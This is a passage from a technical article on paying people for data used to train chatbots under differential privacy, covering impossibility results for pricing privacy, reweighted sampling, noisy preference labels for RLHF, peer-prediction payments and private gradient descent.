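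Individual levels can also introduce risks that ε doesn't show. A buyer can use the data of people who want stricter privacy less often, instead of giving it less weight. In one such method, which Chaudhuri and colleagues included in their simulations, the largest ε anyone chose determines how often everyone else's data is used. If that ε is 1, the buyer uses the data of someone who asked for 0.1 about 6% of the time, with noise that protects it only at ε = 1. If it is 3, the chance falls to 0.6%, but the protection when the data is used is much weaker. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) shows that a person's risk in sampling schemes depends on what other people choose, even though everyone's formal guarantee still holds. A central organiser can expose a chosen target by setting other people's levels, and a group of participants can do the same by colluding. The attacks succeeded against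 62% of the targeted people. The weighted average avoids this problem because the protection it gives a person depends only on the ratio of their weight to the noise.

No method can offer unequal levels if it must also hide which level each person chose. Cyffers and Ziani prove this in two steps. Suppose the strictest level anyone might choose is 0.01, and changing a person's data and level together may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the stricter of the two levels. Replacing Ana's record with one at level 0.01 changes the probabilities by a factor of at most e^0.01, and replacing that with any other record changes them by at most e^0.01 again. Ana's ε is therefore at most 0.02, even if she was willing to accept 1. Schemes with individual levels therefore protect people's data but not the privacy levels they chose.

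## When the price people ask says something about their data

Suppose an AI company offers to buy chats about health, and 10% of its users have a certain diagnosis. Of those users, 60% ask for more than $20 per unit of ε, compared with 5% of the others. An insurer that learns Ana asked for more than $20 can raise its estimate that she has the diagnosis from 10% to 57%. Her request multiplies the insurer's odds by 12, about as much as a privacy loss of 2.5 allows, before she has sold any data. If the company had posted a price of $20 instead, the insurer could have learned the same thing from her refusal.

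The insurer doesn't need to see Ana's request to learn something from it. In the schemes described so far, the reported sensitivities determine the weights, the noise and the total payment, so they influence what the buyer publishes. Chaudhuri and Courtade (2025) point out in *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* that the usual definition of differential privacy with individual levels does not limit what this reveals about the sensitivities. The definition compares two datasets in which one person's answer differs but everyone's privacy level is the same. A program that publishes the full list of levels satisfies it, because the program never reads an answer.

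In the most extreme example, everyone who is ill demands an ε of 0 and everyone else accepts any privacy loss. The buyer weights each person's answer in proportion to their ε. The result has no noise if at least one healthy person takes part and is pure noise if everyone is ill, so pure noise reveals that everyone is ill.

### Why the buyer cannot simply pay for the leak

The obvious remedy is to count the leak as part of the privacy loss and compensate people for it. Ghosh and Roth prove that this is impossible under five conditions:

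1. People report their sensitivities to the buyer, and ε covers these reports as well as the answers.
2. Outsiders see the estimate and the total payment.
3. Everyone receives at least c × ε.
4. Sensitivities have no upper limit.
5. At least two thirds of the time, the estimate is close enough to the true count to distinguish a group in which everyone says yes from one in which everyone says no.

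For the proof, take any group of n people. Its estimate falls on one side of n/2 at least half the time, say the lower side. If everyone's answer changed to yes, the probability of an estimate above n/2 would have to rise from at most 1/2 to at least 2/3, a factor of at least 4/3. For this to be possible, the n people's privacy losses must add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

Suppose that everyone in the group has a sensitivity of at least $1 million. The buyer must pay them at least $287,000 in total, so a smaller total has a probability of zero. Differential privacy limits the ratio between the probabilities of an outcome in different groups, so an outcome with zero probability in one group has zero probability in every group of the same size. A total below $287,000 is therefore impossible even for a group in which nobody minds at all. The same argument works for a sensitivity of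 $1 billion or any larger figure, so no finite payment is enough.

A buyer can avoid this result by refusing to deal with anyone above some maximum sensitivity. But Ghosh and Roth point out that those people then drop out of the sample, which was the problem an auction was meant to solve.

### The result without visible payments

The last step of this proof requires a probability of exactly zero and a public total payment. Engineers often use a looser version of differential privacy that lets the guarantee fail with a tiny probability, so an outcome that is impossible for one group can be possible for another. Buyers can also keep payments secret. Nissim and colleagues note that a buyer can then pay everyone the c × ε they claim and publish a noisy count. The payments are finite, nobody loses and the count is accurate, but everyone gains by exaggerating their sensitivity.

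Nissim and colleagues therefore also require honesty, but only from people with a sensitivity of zero. They assume that the buyer pays finite amounts when nobody minds losing privacy, that nobody ends up worse off, and that a noticeable leak can do any amount of harm to a person whose sensitivity is high enough. A leak is noticeable if replacing the person's record could change the probability of some set of results by 1/(6n) in a group of n people, or one in 6,000 for a group of 1,000. Under these conditions, the buyer cannot distinguish a group in which everyone says no from one in which everyone says yes, even if nobody in either group minds losing privacy.

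The proof changes one group into the other in small steps:

1. Start with n people who all say no and have a sensitivity of zero. Let P be the most that the buyer pays anyone when all sensitivities are zero, whatever the answers.
2. Replace Ana's record with a yes and a sensitivity so high that any noticeable leak would cost her more than P.
3. The buyer can't pay this Ana more than P. If it did, someone in her place who said yes and had a sensitivity of zero would copy her report to get the higher payment.
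4. A payment of at most P has to cover her loss, so the published count can't reveal anything noticeable about her. It must behave almost the same with any other record in her place.
5. The count therefore hardly changes when Ana goes from no to a very sensitive yes, and hardly changes again when her sensitivity drops back to zero.
6. Do the same with everyone else. After 2n changes of less than 1/(6n) each, everyone says yes and nobody minds, but the probability of a count above n/2 has risen by less than 1/3. An accurate count would require it to rise by at least 1/3.

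The very sensitive Ana never has to exist. The buyer has to be prepared for her, and that alone makes an accurate count impossible.

The threshold of 1/(6n) can't be much higher. A buyer could pay everyone enough to cover a leak of a few times 1/n, read a few answers at random and publish the share of yeses. With a million users and 1,000 readings, each person would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of having their answer read. This works only if even the most sensitive person puts a limited price on that chance, and the buyer knows the limit.

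The problem also exists without payments. The earlier result that Cyffers and Ziani credit to Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao holds for any private computation. Hiding people's chosen levels limits everyone to twice the strictest one, so if even one person might demand an ε of 0, everyone's ε must be 0.

### Ways around the impossibility results

Each of the known ways out gives up one of these conditions or adds an assumption.

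Nissim and colleagues describe a proposal from 2012 in which the buyer knows the distribution of sensitivities for each kind of answer. Suppose sensitivities range evenly from 0 to $10 among people without the diagnosis and from 0 to $40 among people with it. For an ε of 0.1, the buyer offers everyone the same contract, which pays 80 cents to people without the diagnosis and $3.20 to people with it. In both groups 80% accept, so a person's decision reveals nothing about their diagnosis, and the sellers are a fair sample. If 1,000 of 10,000 people have the diagnosis, the buyer counts about 800, adds noise, divides by 0.8 and typically gets within 24 of the right number.

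The payments would still show who is ill, so the buyer adds noise to them too. In this example the noise has a scale of $24, so nearly half of the sellers would owe the buyer money, although each seller gains on average. The scheme also depends on accurate distributions of sensitivities. If the sensitivities of ill people actually range up to $60, only 53% of them accept. The buyer then estimates 667 cases instead of 1,000, and an outsider who sees a person refuse can raise the estimated probability that the person is ill from 10% to 21%.

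**Approaching people with offers.** In *Take it or Leave it*, Ligett and Roth (2012) assume nothing about the distribution of sensitivities. Their buyer approaches random people, like a surveyor on a street corner, and offers each a fixed sum. Unless nearly all of them accept, the buyer moves on to a new group and offers more. To keep the error within five percentage points two thirds of the time, the buyer sets ε to 0.05, starts with a group of 40,000 people, and raises the price until about 99.4% accept. Ligett and Roth did not try to reduce these numbers. The few people who still refuse can't bias the result much, but the price depends on some of the most reluctant people in the population.

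This scheme needs a different model of cost. ε describes a whole computation, so a person whose cost depended only on ε would lose just as much by refusing as by accepting, and would accept a single cent. Ligett and Roth therefore split the computation into two parts. One counts the people who accepted, and the other uses the sellers' answers and imposes a cost only on them. A refusal still reveals a little, and the buyer doesn't pay for it. Someone with a sensitivity of $1,000 could lose up to $50 just by being asked, so the participation constraint no longer holds for everyone. Honesty is also guaranteed in only one direction, since everyone accepts a price that covers their full loss, but some people may accept less because refusing would hurt them too.

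Nissim and colleagues keep the participation constraint and restrict how people's sensitivity to privacy loss can depend on their data. They assume that ill people mind losing privacy at least as much as healthy people do. They also assume that Ana, if she is ill, worries only about whether outsiders can distinguish her from a healthy person who minds no more than she does.

Their buyer divides a budget equally. With $10,000 for 10,000 people and an ε of 0.1, everyone with a sensitivity of up to $5 sells their answer for $1. The buyer pays the rest nothing and counts them as healthy. An ill person with a sensitivity of $50 loses nothing, because the count would be the same if she were healthy and had the same or a lower sensitivity. Outsiders must not see that she received no payment. Sellers lose at most 50 cents, and the buyer pays twice that because sensitivity times ε is only an upper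 bound on the loss. The extra 50 cents makes honesty their best choice whatever their exact loss.

The count misses ill people whose sensitivities are above the limit. If 1,000 people are ill and 300 of them have sensitivities above a $5 limit, the buyer counts about 700. A larger budget raises the limit, but Nissim and colleagues prove that no truthful scheme with finite payments can be accurate for every possible set of sensitivities, even under their assumption.

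**Changing the definition of privacy.** Chaudhuri and Courtade compare a dataset that includes Ana with one that doesn't, instead of changing her answer and keeping her level. Her level then disappears along with her answer. They call this add-remove heterogeneous differential privacy. If (x, ε) is a person's answer and chosen level, a computation M satisfies the definition when, for every dataset D and every set S of possible outputs,

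e^−ε ≤ Pr[M(D plus (x, ε)) ∈ S] / Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε.

A program that publishes the list of levels or the exact number of participants fails this test. The result about the strictest level also doesn't apply under this definition. Replacing a record at level 1 with one at level 0.01 now counts as a removal and an addition, so it can change probabilities by a factor of up to e^1.01, while the stricter definition allowed only e^0.01.

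Chaudhuri and Courtade's main result is that simple methods satisfy the definition without any knowledge of how answers and levels are related. In one of them, the buyer weights each answer by a number no larger than half the person's ε, adds noise to the total, and divides by a noisy total of the weights. Chaudhuri and Courtade also work out what the definition protects against. Suppose an outsider knows Ana's record and everyone else's, and has to decide whether hers is in the data. At ε = 1, no strategy can guarantee more than a 73% chance of being right both when her record is in the data and when it isn't. At ε = 0, the outsider can do no better than flip a coin. Under the usual definition the outsider could be certain, because the buyer may publish the number of participants.

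The protection is weaker when outsiders know that Ana took part. Suppose she would choose a level of 0.1 if ill and 3 if healthy. Switching between the two possible records means removing one and adding the other, so the result can change an outsider's odds that she is ill by a factor of up to e^3.1, or about 22. An ill person's privacy then depends on how much privacy loss healthy people accept. A buyer who uses this definition should therefore keep the list of participants secret. The buyer would also need payments that don't reveal people's levels, which Chaudhuri and Courtade do not try to design.

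### When cautious people are missing from the data

The new definition also leads to biased results. A person who demands an ε of 0 must leave no trace in the output, so a buyer can't even count the participants correctly on average. With many people, the estimated average approaches the true average plus Cov(x, w)/E[w], where x is a person's answer, w is the weight it gets, Cov(x, w) measures how answers and weights vary together, and E[w] is the average weight. If the 10% of users who are ill choose an ε of 0.1, the others choose 1, and the weights are proportional to 1 − e^−ε, the buyer will estimate that 1.6% of users are ill, and collecting more data won't correct the error.

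Any scheme that buys less data from people who mind losing privacy more, as the payment schedule does, has this problem if their data differ from other people's. Chaudhuri and Courtade (2024, *Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated*) consider a group in which half the people demand complete privacy and the other half have no objections. If people's answers are unrelated to their privacy demands, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the group size n grows. If the two may be related in any way, the worst-case error stays the same as the group grows. For example, if 20% of the half with no objections say yes, the share in the whole group could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on the other half's answers.

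### Buying at random and reweighting

Statisticians can correct for missing people if they know how likely each person was to be included. *Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply* (Roth and Schoenebeck, 2012) uses this idea to buy survey answers. The buyer approaches random people and asks each what taking part would cost them. It then draws a random price and buys the answer if the price is at least the stated cost. A person's statement doesn't affect the price, so they do best by stating their true cost. People with higher costs sell less often, so the buyer gives their answers more weight. If someone with cost c sells with probability A(c), their answer counts 1/A(c) times. The buyer adds up the weighted answers and divides by the number of people it approached. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and its average equals the true share no matter how costs and answers are related.

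Suppose a company asks 1,000 random users whether its chatbot's health advice helped them. The 800 users without a diagnosis would answer for $4, and 60% of them would say yes. The 200 with a diagnosis would answer for $45, and 10% of them would say yes. So 50% of all the users would say yes. The company offers a random price, which is $50 one time in five and $5 otherwise. Users with a diagnosis accept only the $50 offer, so each of their answers counts five times.

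| Offer | Expected payments | Average estimate | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 to everyone | $4,000 | 60% | 10 |
| $50 to everyone | $50,000 | 50% | 1.6 |
| $50 to only 264 people | $13,200 | 50% | 3.1 |
| Random price, no reweighting | $13,200 | 58% | 7.8 |
| Random price, reweighted | $13,200 | 50% | 1.8 |

The random price with reweighting is almost as accurate as paying everyone $50, at about a quarter of the cost.

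Roth and Schoenebeck also work out the best distribution of prices when the buyer knows how costs are distributed but not how they relate to the answers. A person's chance of selling is then proportional to 1/√ψ(c), where ψ(c) is the virtual cost, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, someone with four times the virtual cost sells half as often. If the virtual cost falls as cost rises over some range, the buyer gives a range of people the same chance. Chen, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation*, find the best truthful mechanism for buying data on a given expected budget when costs and data may be related in the worst possible way. They extend it to regression, where a person's cost may depend on the outcome being predicted but not on the variables used to predict it.

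Large weights can make the result erratic. In the example, the typical error would rise from 1.8 points to 3.1 if the company counted noes instead of yeses, because most of the answers that count five times are noes. According to *Worth Weighting?* (2017), a paper on survey experiments, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is known to be highly variable, and a version called the Hájek estimator is slightly biased but often has a smaller error. The Hájek estimator divides by the total of the weights instead of the number of people approached. In the example, its typical error is about 2.1 points whichever answer the company counts.

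The correction works only for people who had some chance of selling. As *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* (2018) notes, a buyer who never purchases from some people learns nothing about their data, so its estimate can't be unbiased. To avoid this, the buyer must sometimes offer a price high enough for the most reluctant person. In *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition* (2021), the reweighted average is unbiased only for the people who take part, so a low participation rate can still bias it. Reweighting can't correct for the absence of users who switch off data sharing and never see an offer.

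Roth and Schoenebeck's costs are fixed amounts for taking part, and their scheme has no privacy guarantee. If the company adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to the weighted total, an answer that counts once has a privacy loss of 0.1 and an answer that counts five times has a loss of 0.5. People with a diagnosis sell one time in five, so their average loss is also 0.1. Under the linear model, compensating them costs as much on average as buying a loss of 0.1 from each of them. Random prices therefore save money on costs that don't depend on ε, such as time or effort, but not on compensation for privacy loss.

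The same arithmetic applies to any weighted total with a fixed amount of noise. For the total to be right on average, every answer must have the same average weight, which requires everyone to have the same average ε. A buyer who saves money by buying less ε from privacy-sensitive people gets a biased result whenever those people's data differ from everyone else's.

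## Buying preference labels

Preference labels fit the scheme better than any other user data. Each label is a choice between two answers and has limited influence on training. The question can come from a public list, so that only the choice needs protection.

### From labels to a reward model

Developers use labels to train a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. The usual assumption, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links the scores r of two answers to people's choices:

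Pr[a person prefers A to B] = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

An answer that scores 1.5 points higher than the other answer wins 82% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible.

The developer then uses the scores to change the chatbot in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the common version, the chatbot learns to give higher-scoring answers but is penalised for drifting away from its earlier behaviour. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(η × score), where η sets how far the chatbot may move. At η = 1, the answer that scores 1.5 points more than its rival becomes 4.5 times as likely, relative to that rival, as it was before. A simpler method leaves the chatbot unchanged, lets it write several answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one.

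Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, explain why one label has limited influence on a reward model. They train only the model's last layer, which turns a list of features of each answer into a score. In each training step, a label shifts this layer by the difference between the two answers' feature lists, times a number between 0 and 1. If no feature list is longer than L, the shift is at most 2L, and the developer can set the noise according to that limit. The shift has no such limit when the developer trains the chatbot directly, because calculating it involves dividing by the probability of an answer, which can be close to zero. The developer then has to trim large shifts, which distorts the training.

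Labels can still be sensitive. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investment advisers who reveal their own strategies and appetite for risk when they rate a model's recommendations. Label privacy protects these choices. If two datasets contain the same questions and answers but differ in one person's label, training must be almost equally likely to produce any given result from either.

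### What a noisy label is worth

The simplest way to provide label privacy is randomized response, the local method described in the first section for a yes-or-no question. Ana's phone sends her true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise.

The buyer has to allow for the flips when it trains the reward model. Suppose the model's current scores imply an 82% probability that a person prefers A. At ε = 1 the phone flips 27% of labels, so the buyer should expect to receive a label for A 65% of the time. It uses 65% as the predicted probability of that label when it updates the scores.

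The flips bring 82% down to 65%, so the distance from an even split shrinks from 32 points to 15, a factor of 0.46. A signal 0.46 times as strong takes 1/0.46², or 4.7, times as many labels to detect. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, put this in a formula. When n people send labels through randomized response, the labels are worth as much as

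n × [(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)]²

clean ones. The factor in front of the square is the hyperbolic tangent of ε/2, so the value of a noisy label is tanh²(ε/2).

The formula applies to questions that divide people evenly. If 90% of people prefer A, a label at ε = 1 is worth 9% of a clean one instead of 21%, because the flips add the same amount of noise to answers that vary less.

Wu and colleagues do not discuss prices. The following table combines their formula with the two earlier cost formulas to estimate roughly what a buyer would pay for the equivalent of 1,000 clean labels from people with a sensitivity of $1. The estimate covers compensation but not information rent.

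| Privacy loss ε | Chance that the label is true | Value compared with a clean label | People needed | Total cost, c × ε | Total cost, (e^ε − 1) × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.25% | 400,700 | $40,100 | $42,100 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 6% | 16,700 | $8,300 | $10,800 |
| 1 | 73% | 21% | 4,700 | $4,700 | $8,000 |
| 2 | 88% | 58% | 1,700 | $3,400 | $11,000 |
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 1,200 | $3,700 | $23,300 |
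| 4 | 98% | 93% | 1,100 | $4,300 | $57,700 |

Under the linear model, a dollar buys the most information at an ε of about 2.2, but the model is unreliable there because a person's real loss can be 3.6 times c × ε. Under the exponential formula, the best ε is 1.1, where the phone reports the true preference three times in four and a label is worth a quarter as much as a clean one. The exact optimum is therefore uncertain, but under both formulas, buying an ε of 0.1 from everyone costs five to twelve times as much as buying the same information at the best ε from fewer people. Local privacy had the same increasing returns when the buyer was estimating an average.

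### Training on noisy labels

Wu and colleagues tested randomized response on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They took 38,821 pairs of answers from a public dataset collected by Anthropic, randomly flipped some of the labels and trained a reward model on the pairs. They then trained the language model on cautious estimates of the reward model's scores, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The middle column of the table shows what their formula gives for the 38,821 labels, and the win rate comes from held-out preference pairs.

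| Training | Most that the labels are worth, in clean labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | – | 53.8% |
| ε = 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| ε = 0.5 | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| ε = 2 | 22,500 | 60.7% |
| Clean labels, different method | 38,821 | 70.4% |

At ε = 0.1 the labels did not improve the model, which is unsurprising if 38,821 of them contain only as much information as 97 clean ones. At ε = 2 the model gained about seven points. The model that learned from clean labels gained 17, but it was trained with direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, so part of the gap may come from the method and not the noise. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to both the flipped labels and their own cautious scoring.

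In these figures, ε applies to each label separately, but a person who sells labels will usually sell more than one. Zhang and colleagues study user-level privacy, where ε covers all of a person's labels together. If Ana gives 50 labels and her total ε is 8, randomized response can use only 0.16 for each. Her phone then reports her true answer 54% of the time, and by the formula above her 50 labels are worth a third of one clean label. If she answered only four questions, at ε = 2 each, her labels would be worth 2.3 clean ones. A buyer who uses randomized response should therefore ask each person only a few questions.

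Zhang and colleagues prove the same point in general. With randomized response, the error of the reward model grows with the number of labels per person if the total ε stays fixed. Their own method trusts the buyer with the raw labels and adds noise during training. In each step it works as follows:

1. The buyer picks a random group of people and averages the shifts that each person's labels call for.
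2. It checks, with some noise for privacy, whether most of these averages lie close together. If they don't, training stops.
3. It drops people whose averages lie far from the others.
4. It averages the rest and adds noise in proportion to how close together they are.

As each person provides more labels, people's averages become steadier and closer together, so the buyer can add less noise. Standard methods instead match the noise to a fixed limit. With 50 labels per person, Zhang and colleagues' method needed 0.46 units of noise at ε = 3, while a standard method needed 1.18. At ε = 1 their method had no advantage, needing 2.43 units compared with 2.40 for the standard method.

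They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with 1,800 users who contributed 50 labels each. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those of the model before preference training. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the trained version won 63% of comparisons at ε = 8 but only 39% at ε = 3. Every other private method they tried at ε = 3 also stayed below 50%, so a buyer who had paid these 1,800 people for an ε of 3 would have ended up with a worse model than it started with. Training at ε = 8 improved the summaries, but the linear model of cost fails at that level.

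### What the question gives away

Zhang and colleagues treat the questions as public because developers often draw them from existing datasets. Cho and Sun object that a real user's question can reveal far more than the label does. In their example, a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area tells a chatbot about being diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's disease two years earlier, describes hand tremors and poor sleep, and asks about switching from one named drug to another. The message doesn't include the user's name, but few people fit the description. The chatbot's replies repeat the diagnosis and the rough age. If the user then marks one reply as better, label privacy protects only that choice.

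A buyer can avoid the problem by writing the questions itself and paying users to compare the answers, but it then doesn't learn what people ask when they need help. If it wants labels from live conversations, it must protect the whole record: the question, both answers and the label.

Cho and Sun do this by adding noise only when training the reward model. Anything the developer does later with the scores causes no further privacy loss, because the developer never goes back to the records. They sampled 40,000 dialogues from Anthropic's dataset, trained on 32,000 and tested on the rest. They froze Google's Gemma-2B-IT and trained only a final layer that turned its features into scores.

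| ε | Cho and Sun's reward model | Private direct preference optimization | Private RLHF in two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.9% | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| 1 | 59.4% | 51.9% | 52.9% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 52.0% | 52.8% |

The figures show how often each method ranked the answer people preferred above the other one, so random guessing would get 50%. The comparison isn't exact because Cho and Sun's model ranks answers by score, whereas the other two methods each produce a chatbot, and the researchers ranked answers by how likely that chatbot was to write them.

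The most important result for a buyer is that a larger ε adds little accuracy. At $1 per unit of ε per record, 32,000 records cost $16,000 at ε = 0.5 and $64,000 at ε = 2, and the extra $48,000 buys less than one point of accuracy. Cho and Sun suspect that the frozen features limit accuracy, so a more flexible reward model might gain more from a larger ε.

A small ε adds less error here than in randomized response because this is central privacy. In Cho and Sun's analysis, the error has one part that shrinks as 1/n with n records, and another, due to privacy, that shrinks as 1/(n²ε²). Constants aside, the privacy part is negligible once n is well above 1/ε². In Wu and colleagues' analysis of randomized response, privacy multiplies the whole error by a factor that doesn't shrink as the buyer collects more labels. The warning against buying a little from everyone therefore applies only to local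 privacy. However, Cho and Sun's guarantee covers a single record rather than a person's whole chat history.

### Paying for agreement

All the payment schedules so far assume that the data can be verified, but a preference label is an opinion that nobody can check. If the buyer pays Ana $1 for a label at ε = 1, she can click a button without reading the answers. This saves her time and costs her no privacy, because the click reveals nothing about her. The schedule gives her a reason to report her sensitivity honestly but no reason to label honestly.

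*Buying Private Data without Verification*, by Ghosh, Ligett, Roth and Schoenebeck, solves this by paying people according to how well their answers agree with other people's. It builds on peer prediction, a method from 2005 that relies on each person's opinion being evidence about what others think. For example, someone who prefers answer A will give a higher estimate of A's popularity than someone who prefers B.

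Suppose a company asks 10,000 users to choose between A and B. Users who prefer A expect 60% of the others to agree, and users who prefer B expect only 40% to choose A. The company treats each vote as a bet on the result:

1. It counts the votes for A, treating people who don't answer as votes for B, and adds Laplace noise of scale 10, so ε is 0.1.
2. It pays everyone who chose A $5 × (A's share − 45%).
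3. It pays everyone who chose B $5 × (55% − A's share).

Ana prefers A and expects its share to be 60%. She expects to receive 75 cents if she reports her preference truthfully and to owe 25 cents if she lies. Her sensitivity is $3, so her privacy loss costs her at most 30 cents, and she does best to tell the truth. The amounts come from the paper's formulas for a company that wants answers from the 95% of people with sensitivities below $5. The company doesn't ask for anyone's sensitivity and uses the same ε for everyone.

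The scheme assumes that the company and all the users agree on the 60% and the 40%, and that a person's sensitivity reveals nothing about other people's answers beyond what the person's own answer reveals. The users must trust the company with their votes, and payments must stay secret, because anyone who sees Ana's payment can work out how she voted. The company also has to collect money from people whose bets fail, although the paper defines payments as non-negative.

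For preference labels, the hardest of these assumptions to meet is that everyone agrees on the 60% and the 40%. Suppose Erik likes short answers and prefers B, but knows that 70% of people prefer A. An honest vote would cost him 75 cents, and a vote for A would earn him $1.25. The scheme pays people who know their tastes are unusual to hide them, though a company that collects labels from a wide range of users presumably wants to learn about those tastes.

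The truthful outcome is also only one of several, and it holds if everyone expects the others to be honest. If all the users vote for A without reading anything, A's share is 100% and each receives $2.75, almost four times what honest voters get.

### How noise and missing people weaken the payment

The payment works because A-voters and B-voters expect results 20 points apart, but missing answers can erase this difference. If 10% of users might not answer, A's share could be 10 points away from what either group expects, so both groups might face a result of 50%. The paper's payments rise steeply as the missing share approaches half the gap. With the same ε and limit on sensitivities, the company pays at most $1 per person on average if it allows for 5% of people to be missing, $2.50 for 8% and $5 for 9%. At 10%, no payment is large enough.

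The noise the company adds to the total does less harm on average, because it is as likely to raise a payment as to lower it, but it makes payments erratic in small groups. With 10,000 voters it changes Ana's payment by less than a cent, but with 100 voters a payment that averages 75 cents would typically vary by 70 cents in either direction.

Local privacy shrinks the gap between the two vote shares. If phones flip the votes at ε = 1, the 60% and 40% become 54.6% and 45.4%, and at ε = 0.1 they become 50.5% and 49.5%. To give people the same incentive to be honest, the company must pay 2.2 times as much per percentage point of A's share at ε = 1, and 20 times as much at ε = 0.1.

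Ghosh and colleagues also let people choose only between the truth, a lie and staying out, but a person could instead vote by tossing a coin. Someone who prefers A and has a sensitivity of $5 would earn 25 cents on average this way and reveal nothing about her preference. If she votes honestly, she receives 75 cents and loses up to 50, which can leave her with the same 25. If 5% of users stay away, an honest vote leaves her only 10 cents, while the coin toss still earns her 25.

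In *The Value of Privacy* (2016), Wang, Ying and Zhang model people who don't trust the buyer and add whatever noise they like before they report. One of two answers is better, and each person's own opinion is right with probability θ. Everyone knows θ and the cost of privacy loss. The buyer pays each person whose report matches the majority of the others' reports. Wang and colleagues prove that, if payments can't be negative, in equilibrium each person either uses randomized response or sends a report that contains no information.

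They also work out the least that a buyer must pay for a report with privacy loss ε. Under the linear model it is

c × (e^ε + 1)/e^ε × [θ(e^ε + 1)/(2θ − 1) − 1].

For people with a sensitivity of $1, this gives:

| ε | Cost of the privacy loss | Least payment if opinions are right 90% of the time | 80% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.10 | $2.61 | $3.44 | $10.13 |
| 1 | $1.00 | $4.35 | $5.41 | $13.89 |
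| 2 | $2.00 | $9.58 | $11.56 | $27.44 |

In the middle case, ε = 1 and θ = 80%, with many sellers and no reason beforehand to favour either answer, the buyer pays $8.48 for a match and nothing otherwise. Someone who reports with the intended noise matches the majority 64% of the time and receives $5.41 on average, which leaves $4.41 after the privacy loss. Someone who tosses a coin matches half the time and receives $4.24 on average without losing any privacy. Most of the money buys no information, because the prize must be large enough to make a slightly better chance of winning it worth some privacy, and a person who guesses still wins it half the time. At ε = 0.1 the payment is 34 times the cost of the privacy loss, which is another reason not to buy small amounts of ε under local privacy. The price also rises as opinions diverge, and developers need human labels most on questions where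 people disagree.

### Catching careless labellers

In practice, a buyer of preference labels has to pay people for their attention as well as their privacy. Chen and colleagues argued that the linear privacy cost is only an upper bound and that people's real cost shrinks with the square of ε. If so, Ghosh and colleagues' payments become tiny in large groups. By Ghosh and colleagues' formula, a company that wanted a result within about ten points could survey 10,000 people for at most $14 in total, or a million people for at most 14 cents. Those payments are too small to persuade people to read two long answers.

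*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a labeller who reads the answers some of the time and picks at random otherwise. The resulting labels look just like the output of randomized response. A label from someone who reads the answers half the time is worth a quarter of a careful person's, the same as a label from a careful person whose phone adds noise at ε = 1.1. If the inattentive person's phone adds that noise too, the two factors multiply and the label is worth a sixteenth.

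Liu and colleagues mix golden questions, whose answers the company already knows, into the ordinary ones. A labeller receives a base payment, plus a bonus for doing well enough on the golden questions. Knowing this, the labeller will ease off until they only just expect to pass. If a labeller's effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong pass-or-fail verdict would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions, n. Because labellers adjust their effort, the variance of the verdict falls only as 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 golden questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4.

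Good golden questions have a clear answer and look like all the others. Liu and colleagues choose them by taking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. In an experiment with 90 people on the research platform Prolific, they then compared such questions with common survey checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. With either kind, labellers who got every check right were more accurate on the other questions than those who made a mistake, but the gap was wider for the disguised questions. The result shows that disguised questions are better at identifying accurate labellers, but it does not show that a bonus makes anyone more careful.

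Golden questions also conflict with local privacy. If a buyer sees the raw labels, five golden questions are enough to catch most people who answer at random, since only 3% of them get all five right. If phones randomly flip labels at ε = 1, careful people appear to get 27% of the golden questions wrong, and the buyer needs about 45 questions to distinguish them, with 95% confidence, from people who answer at random. Under user-level privacy, each golden question also uses up some of the person's ε, although an answer that nearly everyone gives reveals little about anyone. A buyer whom people trust with their raw labels can check their work with far fewer golden questions and can pay them for a smaller ε.

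## Buying conversations

A developer who buys conversations usually trains the chatbot on the text itself, whereas a preference label only adjusts a reward model. A chatbot can memorise text it is trained on. Private training limits how much any one piece of text can shape the finished model.

### Training with clipping and noise

Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023), in *Have it your way*, describe the standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each training step works as follows:

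1. The buyer draws a random batch of records. Every record has the same small chance q of getting in.
2. For each record in the batch, the buyer calculates the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each of the model's parameters so that the model predicts this text a little better.
3. It clips the gradient. If the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) exceeds a limit C, the buyer scales it down to C.
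4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds noise from a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of σ × C, to every number in the total.
5. It divides by the batch size and updates the model.

Normally distributed noise requires the looser version of differential privacy, because in the far tails of the distribution one record can change probabilities by more than any fixed factor. Engineers therefore add a small number δ to the right-hand side of the definition:

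Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

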